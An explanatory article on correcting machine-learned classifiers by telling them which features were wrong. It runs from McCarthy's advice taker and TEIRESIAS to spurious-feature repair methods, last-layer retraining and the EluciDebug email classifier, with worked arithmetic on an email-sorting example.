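# Correcting machine-learned models by discussing their reasoning: explainability, debuggability and teachability

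## What would it mean to correct a model by discussing its reasoning?

Correcting a model by discussing its reasoning means telling a machine-learned program, in everyday terms, which part of its reasoning was wrong, and having the program behave differently as a result. Most such programs cannot be corrected this way and instead adjust to further examples of right answers. Researchers have pursued correction through discussion, on and off, since the late 1950s.

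For example, an email program might learn to sort incoming messages into folders using examples that its user filed by hand. Her colleague Bob often writes to her about hockey, and she files those messages under "sports". When Bob writes about a project deadline, the program files that message under "sports" too, because it comes from Bob. She can move the message to "work" and hope that the program adjusts in the right way. If the program could accept such feedback, she could instead tell it to ignore the sender and look at the topic.

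### Basic terms

The email program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes (here, the folders). A message's label is the folder the user chose for it. A feature is a property of the input that the model uses, such as the word "hockey" or the sender's name. In the simplest classifiers, every feature has a weight, a number for how strongly it counts for or against a class, and the model adds up the weights of the features present in the input. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible.

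Suppose that training has given "from Bob" a weight of 2, "hockey" a weight of 1 and "deadline" a weight of −0.5, and that a message goes to "sports" when its weights add up to more than zero. Bob's message about the deadline scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it wrongly goes to "sports". "From Bob" has a high weight because all of Bob's earlier messages were about hockey, so his name predicted the folder perfectly. It is a spurious feature, meaning that it coincides with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it.

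If the user relabels the message, training has to bring its total down to zero or below. It could do this by cutting Bob's weight to 0 or by cutting the weight of "deadline" to −2.5. The second change leaves Bob's weight where it was, so his message about lunch next week will score 2 and land in "sports" again. The new label is equally compatible with both changes, but the sentence "ignore the sender" fits only the change to Bob's weight. After that change, the deadline message scores −0.5 and leaves the folder, while his hockey messages still score 1 and stay.

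Patrice Simard, who headed a Microsoft group studying how people teach machines, made a similar point about buying cars in an interview (Microsoft Research, 2019). If a teacher only points at good and bad cars in a parking lot, the pupil may conclude that good cars have an even second digit on the licence plate, because that happens to fit the examples. When people teach each other, they say which features to look at, such as the price, the crash test and the mileage. Simard also observed that companies that buy labels in bulk first write instructions for the labellers, and that these instructions consist of features. The model receives only the labels, even though the reasons for them have already been written down.

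Many classifiers are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the list at one layer for one input is called an activation. A large network has millions of weights or more, which jointly determine these computations, and usually no single weight stands for "from Bob".

### Three properties that come apart

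Explainability is how well one can show a model's reasons to a person. Debuggability is how well a person can trace a wrong output to the part of the model's reasoning that caused it. Teachability is how well a model can take in a stated correction and apply it to new cases.

A system can be explainable, debuggable or teachable without being the other two. Suppose the email program came with an accurate summary showing that it relies heavily on senders and on some forty words. That partly explains the program, but the user still can't tell whether Bob's name or a stray word caused this particular message to be misfiled. Or suppose the program gives no reasons, but an engineer can delete one feature at a time and run the message again. If deleting "deadline" changes nothing and deleting "from Bob" moves the message out of "sports", the engineer has found the fault without an explanation. The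 engineer may still have no way to repair it except by dragging messages between folders. Finally, a teachable program might have a settings box that accepts "ignore the sender" and applies it faithfully, yet never display why it filed anything, so its user would have to guess what to type.

Research has tended to treat understanding a model and controlling it separately. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They write that work on explanation has mostly left people as passive observers, and that work on interactive training has mostly gone without explanations.

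### Programs that people could correct by telling them things

The idea of correcting a program by telling it things is older than most machine learning. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", while knowing little or nothing about how it worked. It would store its information as sentences in a formal logic and combine each new sentence with the old ones to draw immediate consequences. Its own procedures would, as far as possible, be sentences in the same logic, so a statement could change those too. McCarthy contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the programmer issues commands in sequence and has to know the machine's state before adding another. The effect of a declarative sentence depends less on order and on what came before, so afterthoughts are easier to add.

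McCarthy held that a program must be able to take in a statement before it can learn the same thing by itself. He doubted the more obvious route, a network of artificial neurons, because although it can represent any behaviour, the small changes in behaviour that people care about don't correspond to simple changes in the network. He compared this to an organism whose genes were a set of blueprints, in which a random change would usually produce a wart or parts that don't fit together. The advice taker was only a proposal in 1959, but the difficulty McCarthy described is recognisably the one that arises when someone tells a modern network to "ignore the sender".

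In the 1970s, a program called TEIRESIAS supported this kind of exchange. It let a medical expert correct MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics (Davis, 1979, *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*). MYCIN reasoned with rules that experts had supplied, each of the form "if these conditions hold, there is evidence of this strength for this conclusion".

In the session that Davis printed, MYCIN had named two organisms as likely causes of a patient's infection. The expert rejected one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and named two others that should have appeared. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the rejected conclusion. Under this rule, if an organism's category is unknown and it has a certain stain, shape and oxygen needs, there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas*. The expert judged the rule correct but pointed to its first condition, because MYCIN should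 have identified the category as *Enterobacteriaceae*. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have supplied the category, each with the condition that had blocked it, and the expert approved both without changes. A rule therefore had to be missing, and the expert typed one in English.

TEIRESIAS first misinterpreted the new rule, turning two lines of text into four conditions. It printed its version in English, and the expert deleted and reworded conditions until it matched the intended rule. Most existing rules of this type that had conditions on the infection and the culture site also had one on where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed adding that condition, and the expert agreed. The program then reran the whole case. The new results left out *Pseudomonas* and included both missing organisms, because the category was now established, so Rule 184 no longer applied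 and another rule that required the category did. Davis had created the fault on purpose by deleting a single rule, so the session demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

Davis called the expert's task one of "debugging reasoning rather than code", and MYCIN's rules made this possible. Each rule came from an expert and covered about as much as an expert would put in one statement, and MYCIN ran by applying these rules. To explain a conclusion, TEIRESIAS only had to record the rules that MYCIN tried and replay them. To correct a conclusion, the expert added a rule as a sentence, which became part of the program once TEIRESIAS had translated it into code.

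*Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on the system, acknowledges how much this owed to the design. It ranks accuracy above comprehensibility, and describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit". It also questions whether anyone could get a similar account from a program that diagnosed by computing probabilities with Bayes' theorem. Such a program could show its arithmetic at any level of detail, but a physician would still not recognise it as reasoning.

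Some later proposals keep the rules for much the same reason. In *Machine Coaching*, Michael imagines a phone assistant that silences a call during a meeting. When the user asks why, the assistant lists the facts and rules it applied: it is 11:30 on a Tuesday morning, she is in a meeting, and meetings should not be interrupted. She replies that it may interrupt when her spouse calls, and the assistant adds this as a new rule with priority over the old ones. An assistant that learned only from watching her answer the phone might do worse. If her spouse's calls came at night, during a trip abroad, the evidence would equally support dropping the rule against night-time interruptions, which would let anyone's call ring at night. Michael presents the scheme as a way to realise McCarthy's advice taker.

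Davis set out several limits of the approach. It assumes that the program combines its rules in a sound way, so that only their content can be at fault. It also needs an expert who can state what the program lacks. Davis thought it unsuited to the low-level signal processing in speech or scene recognition. Learned networks later did very well at recognising objects in photographs, but they contain no stored sentences for an expert to inspect.

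### An imagined dialogue with an image classifier

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) sketches how such a conversation might go with a deep network that sorts photographs into dogs and fish. It begins with the network correctly classifying a photograph as a fish.

When the user asks for an explanation, LIME alters regions of the photograph, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to show which regions mattered most. The explanation must use units that a person recognises, since nobody can make sense of a list of pixels, and it must identify the regions that actually changed the output. Weld and Bansal are cautious about both requirements, because a separate program divides the photograph into regions without regard to how the network decides, and the simple model is at best accurate for photographs close to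 this one.

The regions make the user suspect that the network is responding to the background more than to the fish, so the user asks which training photographs most influenced the decision. To answer, the machine has to trace its output back to its training data. Weld and Bansal suggest using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed. The photographs that come back contain sea anemones, as the user feared, but they also give some evidence that the network is recognising a clownfish. Examining them more closely won't settle which of the two matters.

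So the user removes the background from the original photograph and submits it again. The machine must accept the altered input and return a new prediction and explanation. This experiment gives better evidence than anything earlier in the exchange, because if the answer is still "fish", the network did not need the anemones. The user of the email program could do the same by resubmitting Bob's message with a different sender's name.

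The dialogue stops there, and the user has learned something about the network without changing it. Weld and Bansal say a person should also be able to adjust the model, as well as ask why the answer was not some other class or what smallest change would have altered it. Adjustment is straightforward in a model that simply adds up separate terms. They cite one that treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because asthmatic patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment. An expert can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero. With a deep network, the person sees only a simplified stand-in, and somebody has to translate any edit to it back into the network. Weld and Bansal think a general method for this is unlikely, because the simplification cannot in general be reversed.

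They also say that the English sentences in their dialogue are for illustration, and that a graphical interface would probably work better. "Discussion" should therefore be read broadly enough to include switching off a feature with a click, provided that the click expresses a reason.

### Five requirements

Comparing the TEIRESIAS session, which ended in a repair, with the dialogue about the fish, which did not, suggests what correction by discussion requires. Designers of interactive systems have drawn up lists of such requirements. Teso and colleagues adopt one with eight principles, including that explanations should be faithful without overwhelming the user and that changes should be easy to reverse. In 2022 they knew of no general method that satisfied all eight. The five requirements below are broader, and each can fail while the others hold.

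1. A shared vocabulary. "Sender" and "topic" must each correspond to something in the model's computation. MYCIN met this requirement from the start because experts had written its rules. An email classifier that works on single words has "from Bob" among its features but may have nothing that amounts to a topic. Language models accept the whole sentence as typed, though that alone does not connect its words to anything they compute.

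2. A faithful account, meaning one that describes what the model in fact computed. If the program displays "hockey" as its reason when Bob's name decided the matter, the user will correct the wrong thing. Weld and Bansal think that faithfulness almost always conflicts with ease of understanding: a full trace of a large network is too long to follow, and every abridgement leaves out part of the cause.

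3. A way for a statement to change the model. The user's objection has to reach the weights, or whatever else determines the output. EluciDebug, an email classifier whose users could adjust the importance of individual words, offered such a route, and according to *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* its users corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently as users of a traditional system.

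4. A change that carries over to new cases and spares what was right. Bob's message about lunch should stay out of "sports" next week, and his hockey messages should still go there. This is harder than it sounds, because people say less than they mean. "Ignore the sender" probably does not cover messages from the payroll office, where the sender is a perfectly good reason for the choice of folder.

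5. A check that the correction worked. TEIRESIAS reran the case and displayed the new conclusions for approval. That confirms the repair of one fault in one case, and Davis acknowledged having considered only briefly what a new rule does to the rest of the store. The email user would want to see the deadline message move, and also a list of every other message that changed folders along with it.

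## Why does correcting a classifier usually mean adding examples?

The user of the email program can correct it only by moving messages between folders, because its training procedure accepts no other feedback. Training repeats one calculation many times. The calculation is short enough to follow by hand, and her judgement enters it only through the label.

### One training step

A simpler version of the program chooses between "sports" and "work" using two features. The topic is +1 for hockey and −1 for work. The sender is +s for Bob and −s for anyone else, where s measures how prominent the sender is in a message. If Bob's name appears in four places, such as the address line, signature, footer and a quoted reply, it affects training in the same way as a single feature with s = 2.

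The program is a logistic classifier. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability that the message belongs in "sports":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%.

Suppose both weights start at zero and the first training message comes from Bob, is about hockey, and has the label "sports". The program predicts 50%. The loss, a number for how far the prediction falls short of the label, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right folder, here 0.69. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which for this classifier works out as

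change in weight = step size × (y − p) × feature

where y is 1 for "sports" and 0 for "work". With a step size of 0.1 and s = 2, the topic's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the sender's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1.

The label appears only in y − p, which is the same for every weight. The two weights change by different amounts only because their features differ in size. The formula doesn't depend on whether a feature was a good reason for choosing the folder.

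The same rule applies to Bob's message about the deadline, which scored 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 when "from Bob" had a weight of 2 and "deadline" a weight of −0.5. Gradient descent cuts both weights equally because the two features are equally present in the message, and the score reaches zero when each weight has fallen by 0.75. The weight of "from Bob" is then 1.25, so his message about lunch still goes to "sports". The weight of "deadline" is now −1.25, which causes a new mistake. A message from someone else about the hockey trade deadline used to score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and go to "sports", but now scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 and goes to "work".

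This argument covers classifiers that learn from labels alone. It doesn't apply to a classifier that reads a written policy along with each input.

### When two features always agree

In the two-feature program, suppose every message from Bob so far has been about hockey and nobody else has written about hockey. The sender feature then always equals s times the topic feature, so every training step changes the sender's weight s times as much as the topic's. If both weights start at zero, the sender's weight is s × w when the topic's weight is w.

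On a message where the features agree, they add up to a score of w(1 + s²) in favour of the right folder. When Bob writes about a deadline, they pull in opposite directions, and the score in favour of the right folder is w(1 − s²). With w = 1, this gives:

| Prominence of the sender | Score when features agree | Chance given to the right folder | Score when features disagree | Chance given to the right folder |
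|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 1.25 | 78% | 0.75 | 68% |
| s = 1 | 2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| s = 2 | 5 | 99% | −3 | 5% |

At s = 1 the program gives both labels equal probability for Bob's deadline message, and above that it is confidently wrong. Training on more hockey messages from Bob makes this worse, because w keeps growing while the ratio between the weights stays fixed, however many we add.

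Only messages in which the features disagree can separate them, and even a few can have a large effect. Suppose training has reached w = 1 with s = 2, and the user then adds five messages on which sender and topic disagree to 95 on which they agree. The program gives the right answer a probability of about 99% on each of the 95, so the sizes of their y − p values add up to only about 0.6. It gives the wrong answer a probability of about 95% on each of the five, so theirs add up to about 4.8. The five therefore outweigh the 95, and training raises the topic's weight and lowers the sender's.

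The sender's weight stops falling when the two sets of messages push on it equally. Call the sender's contribution to the score u. Once predictions are fairly confident, the remaining error on a message is close to e raised to minus its score, so the balance is

95 × e^(−(w + u)) = 5 × e^(−(w − u))

which gives u = ½ ln(95/5), or about 1.5. The topic's weight meanwhile continues to grow. When it reaches 3, Bob's deadline message scores about −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 and goes to "work".

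The sender still has some weight in this solution because it agreed with the label in 95 of 100 messages. If only one message in a hundred disagreed, u would settle at about 2.3, and training would have to run longer before the topic outweighed the sender. With equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing messages, the logarithm is zero and the program gives the sender no weight. Counting each of the five disagreeing messages 19 times has the same effect. Most repairs through data work by reaching this balance.

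### Why deep networks are harder to correct

No single weight in a deep network stands for "sender". Bob's name affects many intermediate values, some of which also respond to unrelated properties. A training step adjusts the weights that produce all of these values.

Deep networks can also rely too heavily on a prominent feature even when the data contain plenty of exceptions to it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data in which one feature predicted the label 90% of the time and a second predicted it less well but was larger in scale. They measured how much more each model relied on the second feature than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models were nearly unbiased, as the arithmetic above suggests, because the two features sometimes disagreed. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and adding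 layers increased it. In pictures that each contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. A few counterexamples that would correct a linear model may therefore not be enough to correct a deep one.

The general problem is usually called shortcut learning, a name from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the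 shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. People would classify by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured that rule over position or pixel count.

Chance can determine which of several rules a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They retrained models while varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. These models had the same held-out accuracy but behaved differently on tests of specific weaknesses. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

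D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified problems from those where the spurious feature really does improve the score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information missing from the photograph, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on similar data. In an underspecified problem, a classifier with the right reasons can score as well as one with the wrong reasons, so the labels don't determine which one training produces. The email example is underspecified because the topic alone predicts the folder. Telling the program to ignore the sender, if there were a way to do so, would not reduce its accuracy.

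### Collecting or writing counterexamples

The most direct repair is to collect more data and hope it includes the exceptions. How well this works depends on whether anyone labels them, as a large study of ImageNet classifiers illustrates. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes that was for years the standard training set for image recognition.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes for features that could trigger a class by themselves. For each class, they split the last layer's contribution to the score into components and showed a person the ten most promising, each with the training photographs that activated it most. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. Bird feeders triggered "hummingbird",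 graffiti triggered "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". Real photographs confirmed the effect, including one of bees on a feeder that four different networks classified as a hummingbird.

They then chose 100 of these features and collected 75 photographs of each that did not show the object that the class names. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a genuine photograph of, say, a hummingbird above one that shows only the feeder, averaged over the 100 classes. A classifier that ignored the spurious features would score 1. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850, which means it ranked 15% of pairs wrongly. The same design scored 0.917, with about 8% ranked wrongly, when it was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes, and then on ImageNet.

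ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so it supplied the missing labelled counterexamples. Even so, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. Models first trained on even larger image collections did hardly any better, and the best scored 0.924. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the test is deliberately hard, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four networks. The scores are therefore useful for comparing classifiers but don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

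After locating the features, the researchers also subtracted the features' positive contributions from the class scores, without retraining. This raised the network used for the search from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. It raised the vision transformer trained only on ImageNet from 0.850 to just 0.859.

Someone who already suspects a particular feature can write counterexamples instead of waiting for them. A counterfactual example is a copy of an existing one with a single property changed and the label adjusted if necessary. The email user could take Bob's message about hockey, rewrite it to be about a deadline, leave his name on it and label it "work". In the first training step, the two versions push the sender's weight in opposite directions by the same amount, so it stays at zero, while both push the topic's weight upwards. The person must know which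 property to change and be able to change it alone, which is easy with a sender's name but much harder with the background of a photograph. D'Amour and colleagues describe using sets of matched inputs like these to test whether a finished model's output changes when it shouldn't.

### Giving rare examples more weight

If some exceptions are already in the training data, training can give them more weight. Researchers usually divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The email program's data has four groups, and "from Bob, about work" is the rare one that causes trouble. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst.

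Three datasets recur in this research. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of groups such as religions or races.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group, so it needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a smaller validation set, which it uses to choose its settings. It trains a classifier once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong. XRM infers the groups without any group labels and passes them to Group DRO.

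*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for these and other methods and adds a new method, also called ProME. The method estimates which training examples conflict with the spurious feature, trains the model to perform similarly on those and the rest, and then refits the last layer on validation data with known groups. Deep feature reweighting, also in the table, refits the last layer of an ordinarily trained network in the same way.

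| Method | Group labels required | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training set, and validation set for choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set, for refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
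| ProME | Validation set, for refitting | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but small differences between the other rows mean little, because Wang and colleagues took the older figures from the original papers and did not rerun the methods. ProME's lead on CivilComments is particularly uncertain because ProME's result comes from a version of the dataset that keeps the identity groups separate, while the result for deep feature reweighting comes from a version that merges them all into a single feature.

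XRM's results suggest that a method can find the groups without anyone naming the spurious feature, but the training data must still contain exceptions. If Bob had written only about hockey, there would be no rare group to find.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which involves training a network in the ordinary way, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The idea is that the network has learned to detect both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives them the wrong weights. If so, the repair only requires fitting the logistic classifier from earlier in this section, with the network's features as inputs. Kirichenko reported that, for networks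 trained on ImageNet, refitting the last layer took minutes on one graphics processor and considerably reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures.

Later researchers saw improvements even when the second dataset seemed no better balanced than the first. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first explanation, a difference in how networks represent examples they have trained on and examples they haven't. They then varied the ratio of rare to common groups, from 1 in 20 up to equal numbers, separately in the original training data and in the data for refitting. Refitting brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data. Some methods that seemed to work without group labels had been improving the balance indirectly, for example by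 giving more weight to examples that the first classifier got wrong.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared four versions of their method's first stage on Waterbirds. The gap in worst-group accuracy between the best and worst versions was 12.2 percentage points before refitting and 1.25 after refitting on the same balanced data. The version without their penalty on unequal performance finished at 90.7% and the version with it at 90.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the balanced data. They also refitted ProME's last layer, reaching 73.8% with balanced training data, where the rarest Waterbirds group had only 56 examples, and 92.5% with balanced validation data. On CelebA, where the rarest training group had 1,387 examples, the difference was less than two points.

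Refitting the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes lose important properties this way. They refitted a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

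Last-layer retraining comes closer than the other methods to following the instruction "ignore the sender", because it changes only how much weight the network's existing features get. But the user still has to express the instruction as a dataset. Somebody must suspect that the classifier relies on the sender, find or write enough messages of each kind, and label each one with its folder and whether it came from Bob.

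### Fine-tuning on a handful of fixes

A developer who finds a fault in a classifier often labels some of the failures and fine-tunes on them. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) measured how many labelled examples it takes to match the improvement they got from at most seven short written rules. They started with classifiers built on the language model T5-large and looked for weak spots, such as restaurant reviews that use words like "bomb" as slang. For each weak spot, they fine-tuned the classifier on between 2 and 128 labelled examples and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

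In two of the three tests, fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to reach that target. One used reviews containing the word "star", and its target was only a rise from 93.1% to 94.5%. The other involved judging whether a text described two people as married.

In the slang test, fine-tuning needed only 16 examples but had a side effect. Murty and colleagues had also prepared 67 control sentences that used the same words literally, such as one about police finding a bomb in a restaurant. The original classifier got all of these right, but as fine-tuning continued, accuracy on them fell substantially and varied widely between seeds. A classifier can fit reviews that call the tacos "the bomb" by treating the word as praise wherever it occurs, because the reviews' labels don't rule that out.

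## How much is gained when a user can name the feature at fault?

Some classifiers are simple enough for a user to edit directly. They combine a list of recognisable features, such as words or medical measurements, and the user can read the list, remove a feature or change how much it counts. If the email program worked this way, its user could carry out the instruction "ignore the sender" by deleting "Bob" from the list, without adding any labels. The gain over labelling is large when labels are scarce or all share the same flaw, but it can disappear when good labels are plentiful.

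### Explanatory debugging

In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed that a program should explain to its user how it reached a decision, and that the user should explain in return where the program went wrong. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, the 2015 paper on the email classifier EluciDebug, bases this approach on two principles, explainability and correctability.

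Explainability means accurately explaining the reasons for each of a program's predictions. The explanation should be sound, so it shouldn't present the model as simpler than it is. It should also be complete, covering everything the model uses, without overwhelming the reader. Soundness and completeness both conflict with readability. Showing only ten of the 10,000 words a model uses makes an explanation easier to read but incomplete, and describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes it unsound. One solution is to choose a model that needs little simplification.

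Correctability means the user can explain corrections back to the program. The explanation should be actionable. In EluciDebug, users make corrections by changing the explanation itself. Changes should be reversible, because users can make a classifier worse. The program should always honour feedback, since people stop giving it when it seems to have no effect. The program should also show the small changes that follow each correction.

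EluciDebug shows the words that influenced the selected message's classification and a chart of folder sizes. Words that favour a folder more strongly appear larger. A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. Arrows then mark every number that changed, and a grey background marks messages that switched folders. An undo button reverses any number of edits.

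### What happens when the user drags a bar

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder by multiplying probabilities:

score of folder = Pr(folder) × Pr(word 1 | folder) × Pr(word 2 | folder) × …

Pr(folder) is the folder's share of the training messages. Each listed word in the message contributes one factor per occurrence, and the folder with the highest score wins. The probability of a word in a folder is

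Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages, p is a smoothing count, and the sums run over all listed words. The smoothing count is normally 1. Without it, one word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the folder's whole score to zero.

Suppose the list has ten words and they occur 90 times in total in the "hockey" folder. The smoothing counts add 10, so a listed word that has never occurred there has a probability of 1/100. If the user drags its bar until p rises from 1 to 20, its probability becomes 20/119, or about 17%. Nineteen real occurrences would have the same effect, so the paper calls these counts "virtual occurrences". If the word's probability in the other folder is still 1/100, each appearance now multiplies the odds in favour of "hockey" by about 17.

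Probabilities within a folder add up to 1, so the drag also multiplies every other word's probability in "hockey" by 100/119. A message that contains four of those words but not the raised one then has half its previous odds of going to "hockey".

Later labels could also dilute the correction. If the folder grew to 900 counted words, 20 virtual occurrences would amount to only 20/929, or about 2%. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling the virtual occurrences as the real counts grow.

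Removing a word deletes its factor from the product. Suppose "Bob" makes up 10% of the word occurrences in "sports" and 1% of those in "work", while "deadline" makes up 1% and 3%. If the folders are the same size, the odds for a message containing both words are 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3 to 1, in favour of "sports". Once the user removes "Bob", the odds are nearly 3 to 1 in favour of "work".

### Editing words compared with labelling messages

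*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* reports an experiment with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to teach a program to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that showed no explanations and accepted only labels.

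The classifier started with the ten words that best separated the folders, because a longer list would have been harder to read. Participants in the EluciDebug group removed most of these, added about 34 words each, and adjusted the importance of words about 18 times. The other group's program reselected its ten words after every label.

The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or misses ones that do. They repeated the analysis with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, using only the labels from each group and ignoring the EluciDebug group's word edits.

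| Average per participant | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word, from labels alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short list, people who could edit words produced better classifiers from about a quarter as many labels. Their longer lists alone probably don't explain this, since going from 10 to 50 automatically chosen words hadn't improved the classifier.

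With every word available, the group that only labelled did better. Each label updates the counts of all the words in a message, so 182 labels train the classifier on a large vocabulary, whereas with ten features most of each message goes unused. The EluciDebug group's 47 labels alone also reached 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 the group achieved with its edited lists. In this task, much of the editing seems to have compensated for a limit the designers had set to keep the explanation readable.

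Plain labelling had an advantage because the label-only group gave more feedback. At equal numbers of actions, counting each label and each word edit as one, that group never did better with either set of features. The researchers suggest combining both kinds of feedback where labelling is quick. They also noticed that the editing tools seemed to discourage labelling. Three people in the EluciDebug group labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

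The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher than the other group on the test of understanding. About three-quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic, such as a word that happened to occur in the training messages. Few people in either group understood that folder size also affected predictions, although EluciDebug displayed it. People with higher scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

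Hockey and baseball messages were both plentiful, and a model trained on ordinary labels could tell them apart. The experiment therefore measured how quickly people can teach a new distinction, which is a different problem from removing a spurious feature.

### Why one named feature can replace many labels

Researchers have experimented with asking people for reasons along with labels since at least 1990. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) describes a document-retrieval study from that year by Croft and Das, in which people labelled documents and highlighted one or two words in each that pointed to the label, such as "goalie" for "sports". Highlighting takes little extra effort because the person is already reading the document. Later theoretical work showed that in some situations it greatly reduces the number of examples a program needs.

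*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyses an exchange in which a program predicts a label for a new example and cites an earlier example with that label as its reason. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the correct label and names a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, if the program calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the user replies that the seahorse is a fish and lives in water.

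In the email program, the exchange might begin with Bob's hockey message filed under "sports". When a message about a project deadline arrives, the program guesses "sports" and cites the hockey message. The user answers "work" and names the feature "mentions a project", so the program stores the rule that messages mentioning a project go to "work". Later, a message arrives about a building project at the hockey rink. The program guesses "work" and cites the deadline message. The user answers "sports, because it is about hockey", and the program narrows its rule to messages that mention a project and are not about hockey. The program uses the sender in a rule only if the user names it as a feature.

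The analysis makes three assumptions. First, the examples fall into m groups, which the program isn't given, and all the examples in a group have the same label. Second, for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every example in one and false of every example in the other. Third, the teacher always names such a feature, rather than one that just happens to distinguish the two examples under discussion.

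Under these assumptions, the program makes at most m² mistakes. Every mistake adds one condition, either by starting a new rule or by narrowing an existing one. A rule always covers the whole group it was created for, so the program never needs a second rule for that group, and there are at most m rules. A rule starts with one condition, and each further condition permanently excludes at least one of the other m − 1 groups, so no rule has more than m conditions. With ten groups, the program makes at most 100 mistakes, even if there are infinitely many possible features.

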